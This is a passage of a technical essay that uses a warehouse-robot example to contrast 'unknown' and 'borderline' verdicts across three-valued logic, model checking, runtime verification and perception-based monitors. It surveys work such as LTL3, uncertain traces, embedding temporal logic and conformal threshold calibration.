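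Godefroid and Huth showed in *Model Checking Vs. Generalized Model Checking* that the faster check gives the same answers as thorough semantics for many temporal formulas of practical interest. The robot's rule is one of these formulas, because "near" occurs in it only once, after a "not". Setting "near" to 0 in every gap gives a real completion with the same result as the optimistic copy, and setting it to 1 does the same for the pessimistic copy. The two methods can disagree only when a property depends on a gap in more than one way, as "near or not near" does.

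### The same equations twice

So far every ½ in the model has meant "unknown". Now suppose the engineer knows exactly where everyone will be, and the loading bay gets a ½ because a man will be standing 2.5 m from the robot, which is a borderline case of "near". The table looks the same, the two copies give the same answer, and "near or not near" still has the value ½. Fine's remedy was to consider every admissible sharpening, much as thorough semantics considers every completion.

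Ciucci and colleagues show that the resemblance is exact. They start from possibility theory, a mathematical treatment of incomplete information. Let E be a set of assignments, each of which makes every atomic proposition either true or false. The necessity N of a statement is 1 if the statement is true in every member of E, and 0 otherwise. Its possibility Π is 1 if the statement is true in at least one member, and 0 otherwise. For any statements A and B:

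- N(not A) = 1 − Π(A)
- N(A and B) = min(N(A), N(B))
- Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B))
- N(A or B) ≥ max(N(A), N(B))

The "≥" in the last line distinguishes this method from Kleene's tables. If E contains one assignment in which the man is near and one in which he is not, then N(near) and N(not near) are both 0, but N(near or not near) is 1. The necessity of an "or" statement therefore can't always be calculated from the necessities of its two halves.

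None of these definitions specifies what the members of E are. If they are the situations that the evidence leaves open, N = 1 means that the statement is certainly true, and Π = 0 means that it is certainly false. If they are admissible sharpenings, N = 1 means that the statement is true on every sharpening, which is how supervaluationists define truth for vague sentences, and Π = 0 means that it is false on every sharpening. Ciucci and colleagues call the proof straightforward, since possibility theorists and supervaluationists use the same definition in different words. Thorough semantics also fits this pattern.

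| Members of the set | True in all | True in none | True in some but not all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions of a partial model | true | false | unknown |
| Situations that the evidence allows | certainly true | certainly false | unknown |
| Admissible sharpenings of a word | true | false | borderline |

### Gaps that depend on each other

Under both readings, three-valued labels fail to record how the undecided cases depend on each other. Suppose three men stand on the open floor at 2.3 m, 2.5 m and 2.7 m, all of them borderline cases of "near". Filling the three gaps independently gives 2³ = 8 combinations, but only four are admissible, because anyone who counts a man as near must also count everyone closer as near. In these four sharpenings, the men who count as near are none of them, only the closest, the closest two, or all three.

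The sentence "the man at 2.7 m is near and the man at 2.3 m is not" is false on all four sharpenings, but Kleene's tables give it min(½, ½) = ½. Thorough semantics doesn't make it false either, because a completion can fill the gaps in any way, and the sentence is true in two of the eight combinations. Ciucci and colleagues make the same point with the word "tall" and a series of increasing heights.

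Unknown facts can be linked in this way too. At the glass partition, "she is at 1 m" and "she is at 4 m" are both unknown, but exactly one of them is true, so only two of the four combinations are possible. If an engineer records ½ for each statement, the record also allows her to be in both places or in neither, which the scanner had ruled out. Labels of 1, 0 and ½ can represent a set of possibilities without losing such information only if every gap varies independently of the others.

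The links have different sources. The woman can't be at both distances because she has only one body, whereas the link between the two men comes from the meaning of "near": if the man at 2.3 m isn't near, the man at 2.7 m can't be either. An engineer can handle both kinds of link the same way, by writing them into the property to be checked, as in "if nobody is in two places at once, then the robot keeps the rule".

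### What the set stands for

The remaining difference is how to understand the set. Ciucci and colleagues illustrate it with a lottery. Everyone in the set of ticket buyers bought a ticket. The set of possible winners could have the same members, but only one of them has the winning ticket. Ciucci and colleagues call the set of buyers *conjunctive* and the set of possible winners *disjunctive*.

The situations the scanner leaves open at the glass partition form a disjunctive set, because the woman is actually at either 1 m or 4 m and the other position is wrong. The cut-offs for "near" at 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8 m form a conjunctive set, because together they describe the word's present meaning and none of them is the real cut-off. According to Ciucci and colleagues, supervaluationists think that no single sharpening is appropriate, while plurivaluationists think that all of them are equally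 good.

Epistemicists disagree. For them the cut-offs form a disjunctive set too, as Ciucci and colleagues point out, because only one of them is correct.

The difference matters when someone tries to turn an inconclusive verdict into a probability. At the partition, an engineer who knows how often the glass produces reflections could reasonably say there is a 70% chance that the woman is at 1 m, and could check that figure against many similar cases. The man at 2.5 m is near on two of the four cut-offs, but that doesn't give him a 50% chance of being near. Unless one of the cut-offs is correct and we don't know which, there is no event for that probability to describe.

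Whether ½ is an acceptable value for "near or not near" also depends on whether ½ means unknown or borderline. George, whose row in the table of four men was incomplete, is either single or not, so ½ is the wrong value for "George is single or not single". Ciucci and colleagues therefore consider Kleene's tables counterintuitive for compound statements about incomplete information. Paul's row was already complete. Some logicians accept that "Paul is tall or not tall" is itself borderline, but supervaluationists reject this. A tester who finds ½ for "near or not near" in the robot's log can therefore report a bug if the glass caused it. If the man on the open floor caused it, she would first have to decide whether "near or not near" can itself be borderline.

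### Lawry's test

Crosscombe and Lawry (2016), in *Exploiting Vagueness for Multi-Agent Consensus*, tell the two readings apart by what someone would learn from each label. Suppose that people below one height are definitely short, people above a greater height are definitely not short, and those in between are borderline. Someone told that Ethel is borderline short learns that her height is between those two heights, but would learn nothing about her height from being told that it is unknown whether she is short.

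The test works well for the robot. A supervisor in another building who hears that a person is "borderline near" can picture someone two or three metres away, but if she hears that it is unknown whether a person is near, the person could be one metre away, four metres away or at any other distance.

But ignorance can be informative when people know what caused it. Suppose the operator has defined "near" as under 2 m, and the scanner can be wrong by up to 20 cm. The robot reports "unknown" only when the scanner reads between 1.8 and 2.2 m, so the person must be between 1.6 and 2.4 m away. A supervisor who sees "unknown" has therefore learned something about the distance, contrary to what Crosscombe and Lawry's example suggests.

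But what she has learned depends on the scanner. A more accurate scanner would give a narrower range, and a blocked lens would give no range. The range for "borderline near" is the same for every scanner because it comes from how people use the word "near". So it is safer to apply the test by imagining a different instrument. If the range changes with the instrument, the label reflected a lack of information.

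Lawry's test doesn't settle the philosophical dispute about hidden cut-offs, since Williamson could also accept that "borderline short" is informative about Ethel's height.

### Choosing a value instead of finding one

We could complete George's row by checking a marriage register, but we can't look up whether Paul is tall. Completing the model for a vague word means deciding where the word begins to apply, and two people can decide differently without disagreeing about any fact.

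Engineers already use partial models that they complete by making design decisions. *Integrating Topological Proofs with Model Checking to Instrument Iterative Design* (Menghi, Rizzi and Bernasconi, 2018) describes a designer planning a vacuum-cleaning robot. Her model has four states, "off", "idle", "moving" and "cleaning", and she writes "?" wherever she hasn't yet decided what the robot should do. One of her requirements is that the robot draws in dust only after it has reached the place it has to clean. The checking program returns "possibly satisfied" because she hasn't decided whether the robot uses suction while it is moving. She can't find the answer by inspecting the robot, because it doesn't exist yet. If she decides that the robot won't use suction while moving, the program can prove that the requirement holds.

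A decision closes these gaps, as it does borderline cases, but they are neither borderline cases nor unknown facts. The designer has more freedom than someone who makes a word more precise. She can turn the suction on or off as she likes, whereas any admissible cut-off for "near" has to count a person at 1 m as near and a person at 4 m as not near. A cut-off also applies to every case. If the operator sets it at 2.4 m, she settles the cases of all three men on the open floor and can't make an exception for one of them.

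The mathematics also involves choice. Godefroid and Piterman show that a satisfying completion exists exactly when one player has a winning strategy in a certain two-player game. That player chooses values for the gaps and wins if the resulting path satisfies the property. The other player chooses which arrow to follow.

When the gaps are unknown facts, nobody can choose how to fill them. The woman behind the glass is at 1 m or 4 m whatever anyone prefers, so we can only hope for a completion in which the robot keeps the rule. With borderline cases, the operator can fill the gaps herself. If the robot drove fast past the man at 2.5 m, she can set the cut-off at 2.2 m afterwards and declare that it never broke the rule. This is a good reason to choose the cut-off before reading the log.

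The theorem about definite answers also means something different in each case. When facts are unknown, no later discovery can overturn a definite answer, and when cases are borderline, no later decision that respects the clear cases can overturn one.

Crosscombe and Lawry simulated a group that fills its gaps purely by agreement. Each of 100 agents began with a random value of 0, ½ or 1 for every statement. At each step two agents met and merged their opinions, unless they directly contradicted each other on more than a set share of the statements. Where one had 1 and the other 0, both moved to ½. Where only one had ½, that agent adopted the other's value. After 50,000 steps almost no ½ remained if the limit on contradictions was 30% or higher. When it was above 40%, the whole group had on average settled on a single set of opinions.

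None of the agents observed anything. That need not be a problem for a statement like "Ethel is short", since a group can settle how to use a word by talking. Crosscombe and Lawry restrict their method to statements that allow borderline cases and exclude "Ethel is strictly less than 1.4 metres tall", on which all 100 agents could agree and be wrong.

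## What does a runtime monitor mean by "inconclusive"?

A model checker returns "unknown" when its model has gaps, but a runtime monitor can return "?" even if it has read every event so far without error, because the run isn't over. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart) defines this "?" precisely, and many later monitors build on that definition. Some of them also allow for missing or incorrect events, which are another reason a monitor may lack information.

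### Every possible continuation

LTL formulas describe infinite traces. They combine atomic propositions with "not", "or" and expressions about time such as "next", "eventually", "always" and "until". A monitor has only read a finite beginning of the trace, so Bauer and colleagues define a three-valued version, LTL3, which considers every infinite continuation of that beginning:

- The formula is true if it holds on every continuation.
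- It is false if it holds on none of them.
- Otherwise its value is "?".

Their example is a known problem in C++. A program initialises its global objects before it enters its main function, but in no fixed order, so a thread that starts too early may rely on a lock that doesn't exist yet. The property to monitor is "no thread starts until initialisation has finished". Until either event happens, some continuations satisfy the property and others violate it, so the verdict is "?". The verdict becomes false if a thread starts first and true if initialisation finishes first, and later events can't change it.

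With only two verdicts, the monitor would have to return true or false before either event had occurred. A tester who read "true" couldn't tell whether the danger had passed or whether nothing had gone wrong yet.

To build the monitor, a program translates the property into an automaton that accepts exactly the infinite traces satisfying it, and translates the negation into a second automaton. In each automaton, it marks every state from which some infinite trace can still be accepted. While the system runs, the monitor follows both automata. If the automaton for the property can no longer be in a marked state, no continuation satisfies the property, so the verdict is false. If the same happens to the automaton for the negation, the verdict is true. Otherwise the verdict is "?". In the worst case, the monitor's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but for a set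 of real specifications, Bauer and colleagues found that the monitors had about as many states as the formulas had symbols.

LTL3 evaluates formulas over whole continuations, so it resembles thorough semantics more than Kleene's tables, and it makes "*p* or not *p*" true from the start. It also detects violations that an awkwardly written formula would hide. For example, "at every moment, either *p* holds or something impossible eventually happens" means the same as "*p* always holds". LTL3 makes this formula false as soon as *p* fails, while a monitor that evaluates the formula piece by piece would keep waiting for the impossible event.

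### Properties that stay inconclusive for ever

No finite trace can prove "every request is eventually answered", because a later request could go unanswered. No finite trace can refute it either, because a waiting request could still be answered. The monitor's verdict on this property is therefore always "?".

Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace "ugly" if no further events can lead to a verdict of true or false. A property is *monitorable* if it has no ugly traces, so that a definite verdict always remains possible.

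| Property | Can a finite trace prove it? | Can a finite trace refute it? | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot never drives fast near a person | no | yes | yes |
| The robot eventually reaches a charger | yes | no | yes |
| No thread starts until initialisation has finished | yes | yes | yes |
| Every request is eventually answered | no | no | no |

Properties like the last one are common. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 formulas from a published collection of specification patterns, and 43 of the monitors (44 by a later count in the same paper) had a single state that always returns "?". An engineer can avoid this by adding a deadline. A finite trace can violate "every request is answered within ten seconds", but this property is stricter than the original.

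*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) keeps the original property and divides "?" into "presumably true" and "presumably false". Its four-valued logic, RV-LTL, evaluates an undecided property as if the trace had ended at the latest event. The request property is presumably false while a request is waiting and presumably true when none is. This is more useful than a constant "?", but the verdict can switch back and forth any number of times.

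Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, replaces "?" with a prediction of true or false and a confidence score. The method assumes that the system is a Markov chain with finitely many states, which means that it moves between states with fixed probabilities, and that none of these is below a known minimum. The monitor builds the chain that best explains the trace, using only the states and transitions it has seen. Fischer proves that the property holds in this chain with probability either 0 or 1, so the monitor can always predict one or the other. For example, suppose the property is that every request gets an answer, and the system keeps returning to the same few states. If one of those states is an answer, the property holds with probability 1 and the prediction is true. If they include a request but no answer, the prediction is false.

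The confidence score compares this chain with rival chains that would reverse the prediction. A rival must contain an exit from the loop that the system never took. If every transition has a probability of at least 0.1 and the system has passed the supposed exit 50 times, the observed run is at most about 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, as likely under the rival as under the best chain. The exit becomes less plausible the longer the system stays in the loop. This assumes that the probabilities stay fixed, which would not hold in a warehouse that changes its layout or hires more staff.

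### What the observer knows

Bollig's three verdicts depend on every execution compatible with the observations so far. In terms of knowledge, the verdict is true if the observer knows that the property holds, false if she knows that its negation holds, and "?" if she knows neither.

LTL3 is the special case in which the observer sees every proposition and the system could do anything. Hiding propositions from her can only create more "?" verdicts, while telling her how the system works can remove some. In one of Bollig's examples, a system idles for a while and then enters either a recovery mode or a success mode. The observer can see the modes but not the errors, though she knows that an error occurs exactly when the system enters recovery. For the property "an error eventually occurs", the verdict is "?" while the system idles, then becomes true when she sees recovery or false when she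 sees success. Without knowing how the system works, even an observer who could see errors would never reach the verdict false, because an error could always come later.

Bollig's "?" therefore covers doubts about the past as well as the future. Suppose the warehouse robot drives fast past the glass partition and then shuts down for good. It can no longer break the rule "never drive fast near a person", but the observer still doesn't know whether the woman was 1 m or 4 m away, so the verdict stays at "?". A robot crossing an empty floor also gets a "?", but only because it might break the rule later. The two cases look alike in the log, and neither depends on what "near" means.

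### Lost frames and imprecise thermometers

*Uncertainty in runtime verification* (Taleb, Hallé and Khoury, 2023) surveys the reasons a trace can be incomplete or unreliable. Some are deliberate. An access policy may hide patients' diagnoses from the monitor, anonymisation may replace someone's age with "30 to 40", and an overloaded system may drop events to keep up. Others are accidental, such as corrupted files, broken connections, misplaced logging statements, worn sensors, or computers in a network that hold conflicting copies of the data.

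In one example, a thermometer reads 20 ± 0.5 degrees, and the property depends on whether the temperature is above 20. The true temperature could be anywhere from 19.5 to 20.5, so the monitor can't reach a definite verdict. In another, a drone's altitude is available only as a probability distribution. The monitor can't check whether the altitude is above 3, but it can check whether the probability that it is above 3 is at least 0.99.

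Taleb and colleagues sort such problems into eight types, according to what is available to the monitor. The warehouse examples in this table are new.

| Type | What is wrong with the trace | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One event is missing, at a known place | Camera frame 212 never arrived |
| 2 | An event is known to be corrupt | Frame 212 arrived but failed its integrity check |
| 3 | An unknown number of events is missing, at a known place | The wireless link failed for a while and the frames have no numbers |
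| 4 | Events are missing and nothing shows it | The link failed without leaving a gap in the log |
| 5 | Events are corrupt and nothing shows it | A storage fault changed "person" to "box" |
| 6 | An event is one of a known set | The woman by the glass is at 1 m or at 4 m |
| 7 | An event may or may not have happened | The bumper may have touched something |
| 8 | Two events happened in an unknown order | The robot braked and someone stepped out, in the same time step |

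The thermometer reading belongs to type 6, because the true value is one of the values between 19.5 and 20.5.

Missing data doesn't always prevent a verdict. If the rule is that every alarm must eventually be followed by a reset, a reset after the gap satisfies the rule for any alarms the gap may contain. Types 4 and 5 are more dangerous because they can produce a definite verdict that is wrong. Suppose each *a* must be followed immediately by *b*. If the *b* is lost and the monitor receives *a* and then *c*, it reports a violation that never happened. None of the methods in the survey handles events that disappear silently.

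### Is any of these causes semantic?

The man 2.5 m away on the open floor doesn't fit any row of the table. His distance is in the trace, the reading is accurate enough, and no event is missing or out of order. The closest row is type 6, with the set {near, not near}. But an entry there implies that one member of the set is what really happened, and only an epistemicist would accept that for a borderline case.

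A few of the causes do involve language. Taleb and colleagues describe a log message, "Error reading resource", that programmers use for both disk failures and network failures. If the rule is that every disk failure must stop the program, a monitor reading this log may report network failures as violations. The message is ambiguous, but each failure was definitely one kind or the other. An anonymised age of "30 to 40" is general rather than vague, and the person has an exact age that someone else could look up.

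Another cause is what the survey calls impedance mismatch, where the property and the trace use different quantities. For example, an engineer may want to check *x* and *y* separately when the log recorded only their sum. Both had definite values that nobody wrote down, so this is a case of missing data rather than a problem with concepts.

Vagueness may help cause one item on the list. Programmers give each log message a level, such as "info", "warning" or "error", and the survey reports that they do so unreliably, sometimes giving the same statement different levels in different parts of a program. One likely reason is that nobody has drawn an exact line between a warning and an error. Taleb and colleagues focus on the consequence, which is that a message with too low a level never reaches the monitor if the operator has chosen to record only warnings and worse. The survey classifies this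 missing event under incorrect instrumentation.

### Monitors with more kinds of "?"

Several monitors already report more than one kind of inconclusive verdict. In *System Monitoring with a Five-valued LTL*, Chai and Schlingloff distinguish uncertainty about the future from uncertainty about observations, which may be inaccurate because the people who set up the monitor lack detailed information about the system's design. Their algorithm rewrites the formula as events arrive, and they tried it on a railway case study.

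Taleb and colleagues describe a monitor by Joshi and colleagues that also has five verdicts. Four come from RV-LTL and concern the future. The fifth, "?", appears only when an event has been lost. The monitor can recover if the next event would take it to the same state no matter what happened during the gap.

*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) goes further, with six verdicts. In its simulation, a rover inspects barrels in a nuclear facility, and the monitor sometimes can't distinguish a cut in a barrel from a rust stain, or one kind of radiation from another. One rule is that the rover must not return to base unless it has encountered gamma radiation. In the example run, the rover encounters gamma radiation at the second barrel and correctly returns. But the monitor can't tell gamma from alpha and beta radiation, so "gamma"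 is missing from its trace. An ordinary LTL monitor treats a missing proposition as false, so it wrongly reports a violation.

Ferrando and Malvone prevent this by giving each proposition two explicit labels, one for "true" and one for "false". If the monitor can't distinguish several propositions, it records a label for them only when they are all true or all false. Otherwise it records neither label, and the value of a formula that depends on them can be undefined. The six verdicts depend on which outcomes are still possible:

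| Verdict | Could it be satisfied? | Could it be violated? | Could it be undefined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | yes | no | no |
| False | no | yes | no |
| Undefined | no | no | yes |
| Unknown, but never violated | yes | no | yes |
| Unknown, but never satisfied | no | yes | yes |
| Unknown | yes | yes | yes |

For the rover's return, these definitions give "unknown, but never satisfied". The monitor couldn't identify the radiation at the second barrel, so it can no longer confirm that the rover always kept the rule, but it could still detect a clear violation later. Ferrando and Malvone prove that whenever their monitor returns true or false, a monitor with full information would return the same.

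Whether a verdict is "undefined" depends entirely on what the monitor can distinguish, not on whether the case is borderline. In the model, the camera image is a grid, and each cell either contains a cut or doesn't. The model therefore cannot represent a scratch so shallow that inspectors would hesitate to call it a cut.

*Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2019) describes a monitor with four verdicts. The engineer supplies a model of how the system should behave, and the monitor considers only the runs of that model that fit the observations. If all of them satisfy the property, the verdict is "true under assumption". If all of them violate it, the verdict is "false under assumption". If some satisfy it and others violate it, the verdict is "?". If no run fits, the verdict is "out of model", which means the engineer's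 model may be wrong.

Suppose the property is "*p* until *q*" and the assumption is that exactly one of *p* and *q* holds at each step. The verdict is "?" as long as only *p* appears, and becomes "true under assumption" at the first *q*. If a later step shows both or neither, the verdict changes to "out of model". Assumptions can also let the monitor reach a verdict earlier. In a simulated factory, bottles move along a belt past three positions, and the rule concerns the contents of a bottle at the last position. The monitor with a model of the factory reported a violation soon after a fault at the first position, before the bottle reached the last.

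A borderline case could also produce "out of model". Suppose the warehouse monitor assumes everyone is either "near" or "far", and the perception software reports the man at 2.5 m as neither. No run of the model fits that report. The verdict would correctly indicate a problem with the assumption, but a broken sensor could produce the same verdict.

### Sensor error in recent monitors

Many monitoring tools still treat sensor readings as exact. *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (2026) examines how small errors can add up when a monitor keeps calculating with inexact readings. One remedy is to write each error as a variable. If a thermometer with an error of up to 0.5 degrees reads 20 and then 19, the true temperatures are 20 + 0.5*e* and 19 + 0.5*f*, where *e* and *f* are unknown numbers between −1 and 1.

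If the thermometer is badly calibrated but otherwise steady, both readings have the same error, so *e* = *f* and the temperature fell by exactly 1 degree. If the noise is random, *e* and *f* are independent and the drop could be anything from 0 to 2 degrees. A rule that forbids drops of more than 1.5 degrees is therefore satisfied in the first case and inconclusive in the second, although the readings and error bounds are the same. Recording only "20 ± 0.5" and "19 ± 0.5" would not distinguish these cases, much as separate labels of ½ lost the link between the two possible positions of the woman behind the glass.

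Random noise needs a new variable for every reading, so the monitor's memory use keeps growing. *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* represents the possible values as a zonotope, a symmetrical shape with flat sides that contains every combination the error variables allow. When the shape becomes too complicated, the monitor replaces it with a simpler one that contains it. In *Predictive Zonotope Reduction*, Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues (2026) improve this step by switching among several simplification methods during the run. In tests on a simulated five-joint robot arm that had to stay out of a forbidden region, this raised fewer false alarms than any single method used throughout.

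The monitor for the arm has only two verdicts. It catches every real violation, but it can raise an alarm when the arm is safe, because the simplified shape includes positions that the arm could not be in. An alarm therefore means that a violation is possible. That is a sensible policy for a robot arm, but cases that LTL3 would mark "?" appear in the log as violations.

Other researchers have studied which properties are unaffected by a noisy connection. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) defines a logic with operators for four ways in which a trace can change on its way to the monitor: an event can repeat, disappear, swap places with its neighbour or turn into a different event. The logic can express whether a property is immune to one of these changes. For example, repeating or swapping events can't change whether an error occurred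 at some point, but losing an event can. The problem is practical, since messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order.

### True or false at every step

Bauer and colleagues assume that atomic propositions "evaluate to either true or false" in each state of the system. The later definitions keep this assumption. Fischer treats a proposition as the set of states in which it is true, so every state is either in the set or outside it. Ferguson and colleagues treat a state as the set of propositions that hold in it, so noise can replace one state with another but can't produce a state in which a proposition partly holds. The zonotope monitors allow for uncertain measurements, but the robot arm is still either inside the forbidden region or outside it.

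Quantitative LTL, one of the examples in Gorostiaga and Sánchez's *Monitorability of Expressive Verdicts*, is an exception. It gives each proposition a value between 0 and 1 and combines the values with minimum, maximum and "1 minus", the same operations strong Kleene logic uses. A monitor can rule out some values before it can determine the final one. If *p* has the value 0.5 at some step, "*p* always holds" can't have a final value above 0.5. Like Kleene's ½, the value 0.5 could stand for a borderline case of "near" or for a detection that is right half the time.

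In all of these definitions except quantitative LTL, "?" means unknown, not borderline. It can stand for an open future, a hidden fact or an imprecise reading. The traces contain no borderline cases, but only because something else, usually the perception software, has to classify the man at 2.5 m before the monitor reads the trace.

Suppose the robot drives fast past him under the rule "never drive fast near a person". If the software enters "near", an LTL3 monitor returns false, and the verdict is permanent. If it enters "not near", the monitor stays at "?" only because the robot could still break the rule later. Neither verdict shows that the case was borderline. If the software leaves the entry blank, a monitor like Ferrando and Malvone's will treat "near" as something it cannot observe, although the man is standing in full view.

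## How do borderline cases get into perception monitors?

The perception software that classifies the man at 2.5 m is often a neural network trained on examples. It usually has to output "true" or "false" for every frame, even when people who know all the facts would hesitate, so borderline cases look the same as clear ones in the trace.

### A concept with a radius

In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues present Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL), which they designed for robots that work directly on learned representations, or *embeddings*. An encoder, which is a pretrained neural network, produces an embedding from each camera image, and similar scenes tend to get nearby embeddings. To express "the object is not grasped", an engineer supplies reference images of ungrasped objects. The predicate is true of a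 new image if the distance from its embedding to the closest reference embedding is at most a threshold, ε. The engineer can combine such predicates with "not", "and", "always" and "until", as in LTL.

This avoids building a separate detector for every concept. It also gives every concept an exact boundary, even if the word for it is vague. Kapoor and colleagues describe ε as the "boundary of a concept" among the embeddings.

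In the worked example, the rule is that the object is never grasped, and ε is 0.409. The margin is the threshold minus the distance.

| Frame | Distance | Margin | Monitor's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.327 | 0.082 | +1 (satisfied) |
| 13 | 0.374 | 0.035 | +1 |
| 14 | 0.403 | 0.006 | +1 |
| 15 | 0.427 | −0.018 | −1 (violated) |

For an "always" rule, the monitor takes the smallest margin so far and outputs only its sign, counting zero as satisfied. Frames 12 and 14 therefore get the same output, although frame 14 is almost at the threshold. The distance grows by 0.047, then 0.029, then 0.024, and the last and smallest increase reverses the verdict.

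### What a margin of −0.02 can mean

In the example, the gripper has grasped the object by frame 15, so the violation reflects a real change. But the same margin could also occur if, for example, the gripper stayed open while a lamp went out and the darker image moved the embedding by 0.02. The object would still not be grasped, so the violation would be a false alarm caused by the encoder.

Or suppose the fingers have half closed and touch the object without holding it firmly. An engineer who knows the exact position of the fingers might still hesitate to call the object "grasped". This case is borderline, and the verdict depends on where the threshold was set.

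The monitor outputs −1 in all three cases and the margin is equally small in each, so neither distinguishes them. The value 0.02 also has no fixed meaning, because distances depend on the encoder and on how the engineer measures them.

Kapoor and colleagues also tested ETL on DROID, a collection of recordings of real robot arms. They usually took the correct answers, or ground truth, from the gripper's own position sensor. "Hold" meant a reading above 0.5, and "release" meant a reading below 0.15 after an earlier hold. A gripper at 0.3 was therefore neither holding nor releasing, and one at 0.49 was as definitely "not holding" as one that was wide open. (A thick bottle could also stop the fingers before they reach 0.5, and then the label would simply be wrong.)

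"Release" was hard to detect for a different reason. An open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just let go. The gripper either has or hasn't already held the object, but a single image may not show which. In one test the monitor caught every "release" frame, but only 16% of the frames it marked as "release" were correct, and it agreed with the ground truth in 16% of all frames. Those figures imply that it marked almost every frame as "release". It therefore reported "true" when the answer was unknown, much as a monitor can report "false" for a half-closed gripper.

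### What the calibration guarantees

ETL offers two ways to choose ε. One tries out the distances in a set of labelled recordings and keeps the one with the best F1 score, which balances missed detections against false ones. The other adapts conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a labelled sample into a guarantee about new data:

1. In each calibration recording, take the frames where the label says the predicate is true, and note the largest distance among them.
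2. Sort these distances, one per recording, from smallest to largest.
3. With n recordings and an accepted error rate α, set ε to the distance at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

In a test with a simulated car, n was 40 and α was 0.1. The position is 0.9 × 41 = 36.9, which rounds up to 37, so ε is the 37th smallest distance. The largest distance in a new recording is equally likely to take any of the 41 places when ranked with the others, so the probability that it is no greater than ε is at least 37/41, or about 90%. When it is no greater than ε, the monitor recognises every frame in which the predicate is true.

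The calculation assumes that the recordings are *exchangeable*, meaning that the new one comes from the same kind of situation as the old ones and that their order doesn't matter. New lighting in the warehouse could break this assumption.

The guarantee also covers only one kind of mistake. For the predicate "not grasped", it limits how often the monitor overlooks an ungrasped object, which would cause a false alarm under the rule "never grasped". It doesn't limit how often the monitor misses a grasp. An engineer more worried about missed grasps should calibrate a predicate for "grasped" instead.

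For borderline cases, the most important assumption is that every frame in the calibration set is labelled true or false. The method uses the distance of the true frame that looks least like the reference images, so borderline frames can have a large effect. Suppose that in one recording, the frames with a clearly open gripper are at most 0.36 from the reference images, and a frame in which the fingers touch the object is at 0.41. If the labeller counts touching as "not grasped", the recording contributes 0.41 to the sorted list. Otherwise it contributes 0.36. The theorem holds either way, because it is about agreement with the labels.

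An engineer can hide this choice inside the ground truth, as the simulated car example shows. For the predicate about being close to an obstacle, Kapoor and colleagues defined "close" as less than 0.5 units from a fixed point. ETL reached an F1 score of 0.80 on this predicate (1 is perfect). That score measures how well image distances can reproduce a circle, but not whether 0.5 is the right radius for "near".

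*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, a 2026 paper on a related monitor, extends conformal guarantees to families of rules. The engineer fixes a list of basic formulas about the past and joins them with "and" and "or" to form rules. An arbitrary cut-off in one basic formula affects every rule that uses it.

### One label per object

Other monitors read the output of an object detector. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues introduced Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL) for these monitors in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022). STPL formulas can refer to an object's identity, class, confidence score, position and bounding box (the rectangle the detector draws around it). Their tool checks recordings, while *PerceMon* (2021) checks formulas in a closely related logic as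 the system runs.

Every STPL formula is true or false, even when information is missing. Suppose a formula picks out a woman in one frame and refers to her distance in a later frame, when a van hides her and the detector no longer lists her. Then "she is less than 2 m away" is false, and so is "she is at least 2 m away". But "it is not the case that she is less than 2 m away" is true. The verdict on a hidden person can therefore depend on how the engineer worded the rule.

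STPL does have a code for objects that the detector hasn't classified, but one of the example requirements treats this as a temporary state. A new object must receive a class within one second and keep it until it disappears. Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked this requirement on six frames of street video, spanning a fifth of a second. These are the entries for object 2:

| Frame | Label | Confidence | Left and right edges of the box (pixels) |
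|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cyclist | 0.75 | 479–690 |
| 1 | cyclist | 0.57 | 493–699 |
| 2 | pedestrian | 0.65 | 511–724 |
| 3 | cyclist | 0.59 | 493–705 |
| 4 | pedestrian | 0.80 | 551–658 |
| 5 | cyclist | 0.62 | 506–695 |

The requirement fails at frame 2. The box there is about as wide as in the frames before and after, so the detector probably gave the same object a new label. Frame 4 seems to contain a different mistake. Its box is much narrower and almost matches the box of object 3, a pedestrian, in frames 3 and 5, so the entry probably belongs to that pedestrian. Hekmatnejad and colleagues mention that some objects in the data have tracking errors. STPL would count both changes as violations of the same kind.

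They suggest relaxing the requirement so that the label has to be right in, say, four frames out of five. They also describe how to extend the logic to give an object several classes, each with its own probability. That would preserve the detector's uncertainty between "cyclist" and "pedestrian", but not the reason for it.

### Asking a model that can answer in words

A vision-language model answers questions about images in ordinary language, so it could reply "partly" or "I can't tell". Kapoor and colleagues used one, Qwen2-VL, as a baseline for ETL. They gave it frames from the robot recordings, asked whether the robot had completed a task, and reduced each reply to true or false. Its average F1 score was 0.39, against 0.81 for ETL, but these scores don't show how often it replied with something other than a clear yes or no.

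Some recent systems for answering questions about long videos also turn the question into a temporal formula and keep the two-valued assumption. *NeuS-QA* (2025) defines atomic propositions as statements that are either true or false, and *Incentivizing Vision Language Models to Search for Long Video Question Answering* (2026) treats events at each time step the same way. In one of its examples, a woman spoons yogurt into a bowl. In some frame the yogurt will be half off the spoon, and the system must still label the event true or false.

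NeuS-QA and *RT-NeuS* (2026) represent doubt as a probability. They treat the video as a Markov chain and calculate how likely it is to satisfy the formula. A result of 0.6 might come from a blurred image or from a half-finished action.

*Seeing is Believing* (2025) describes a planner, which chooses a robot's actions, rather than a monitor. Its predicates have three values, which a vision-language model estimates, and it treats uncertainty as a reason to gather more information. That makes sense if the robot can't see whether a drawer is closed. But if the drawer is open by a few millimetres and the question is whether that counts as "closed", the robot could keep looking without getting closer to an answer.

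### Forced, passed on or flickering

A borderline case can reach a monitor in three ways. The table shows how each affects the rule "never drive fast near a person" if the robot drives fast past the man at a distance of 2.5 m and then shuts down permanently.

| Route | What the perception software enters | Verdict on the rule |
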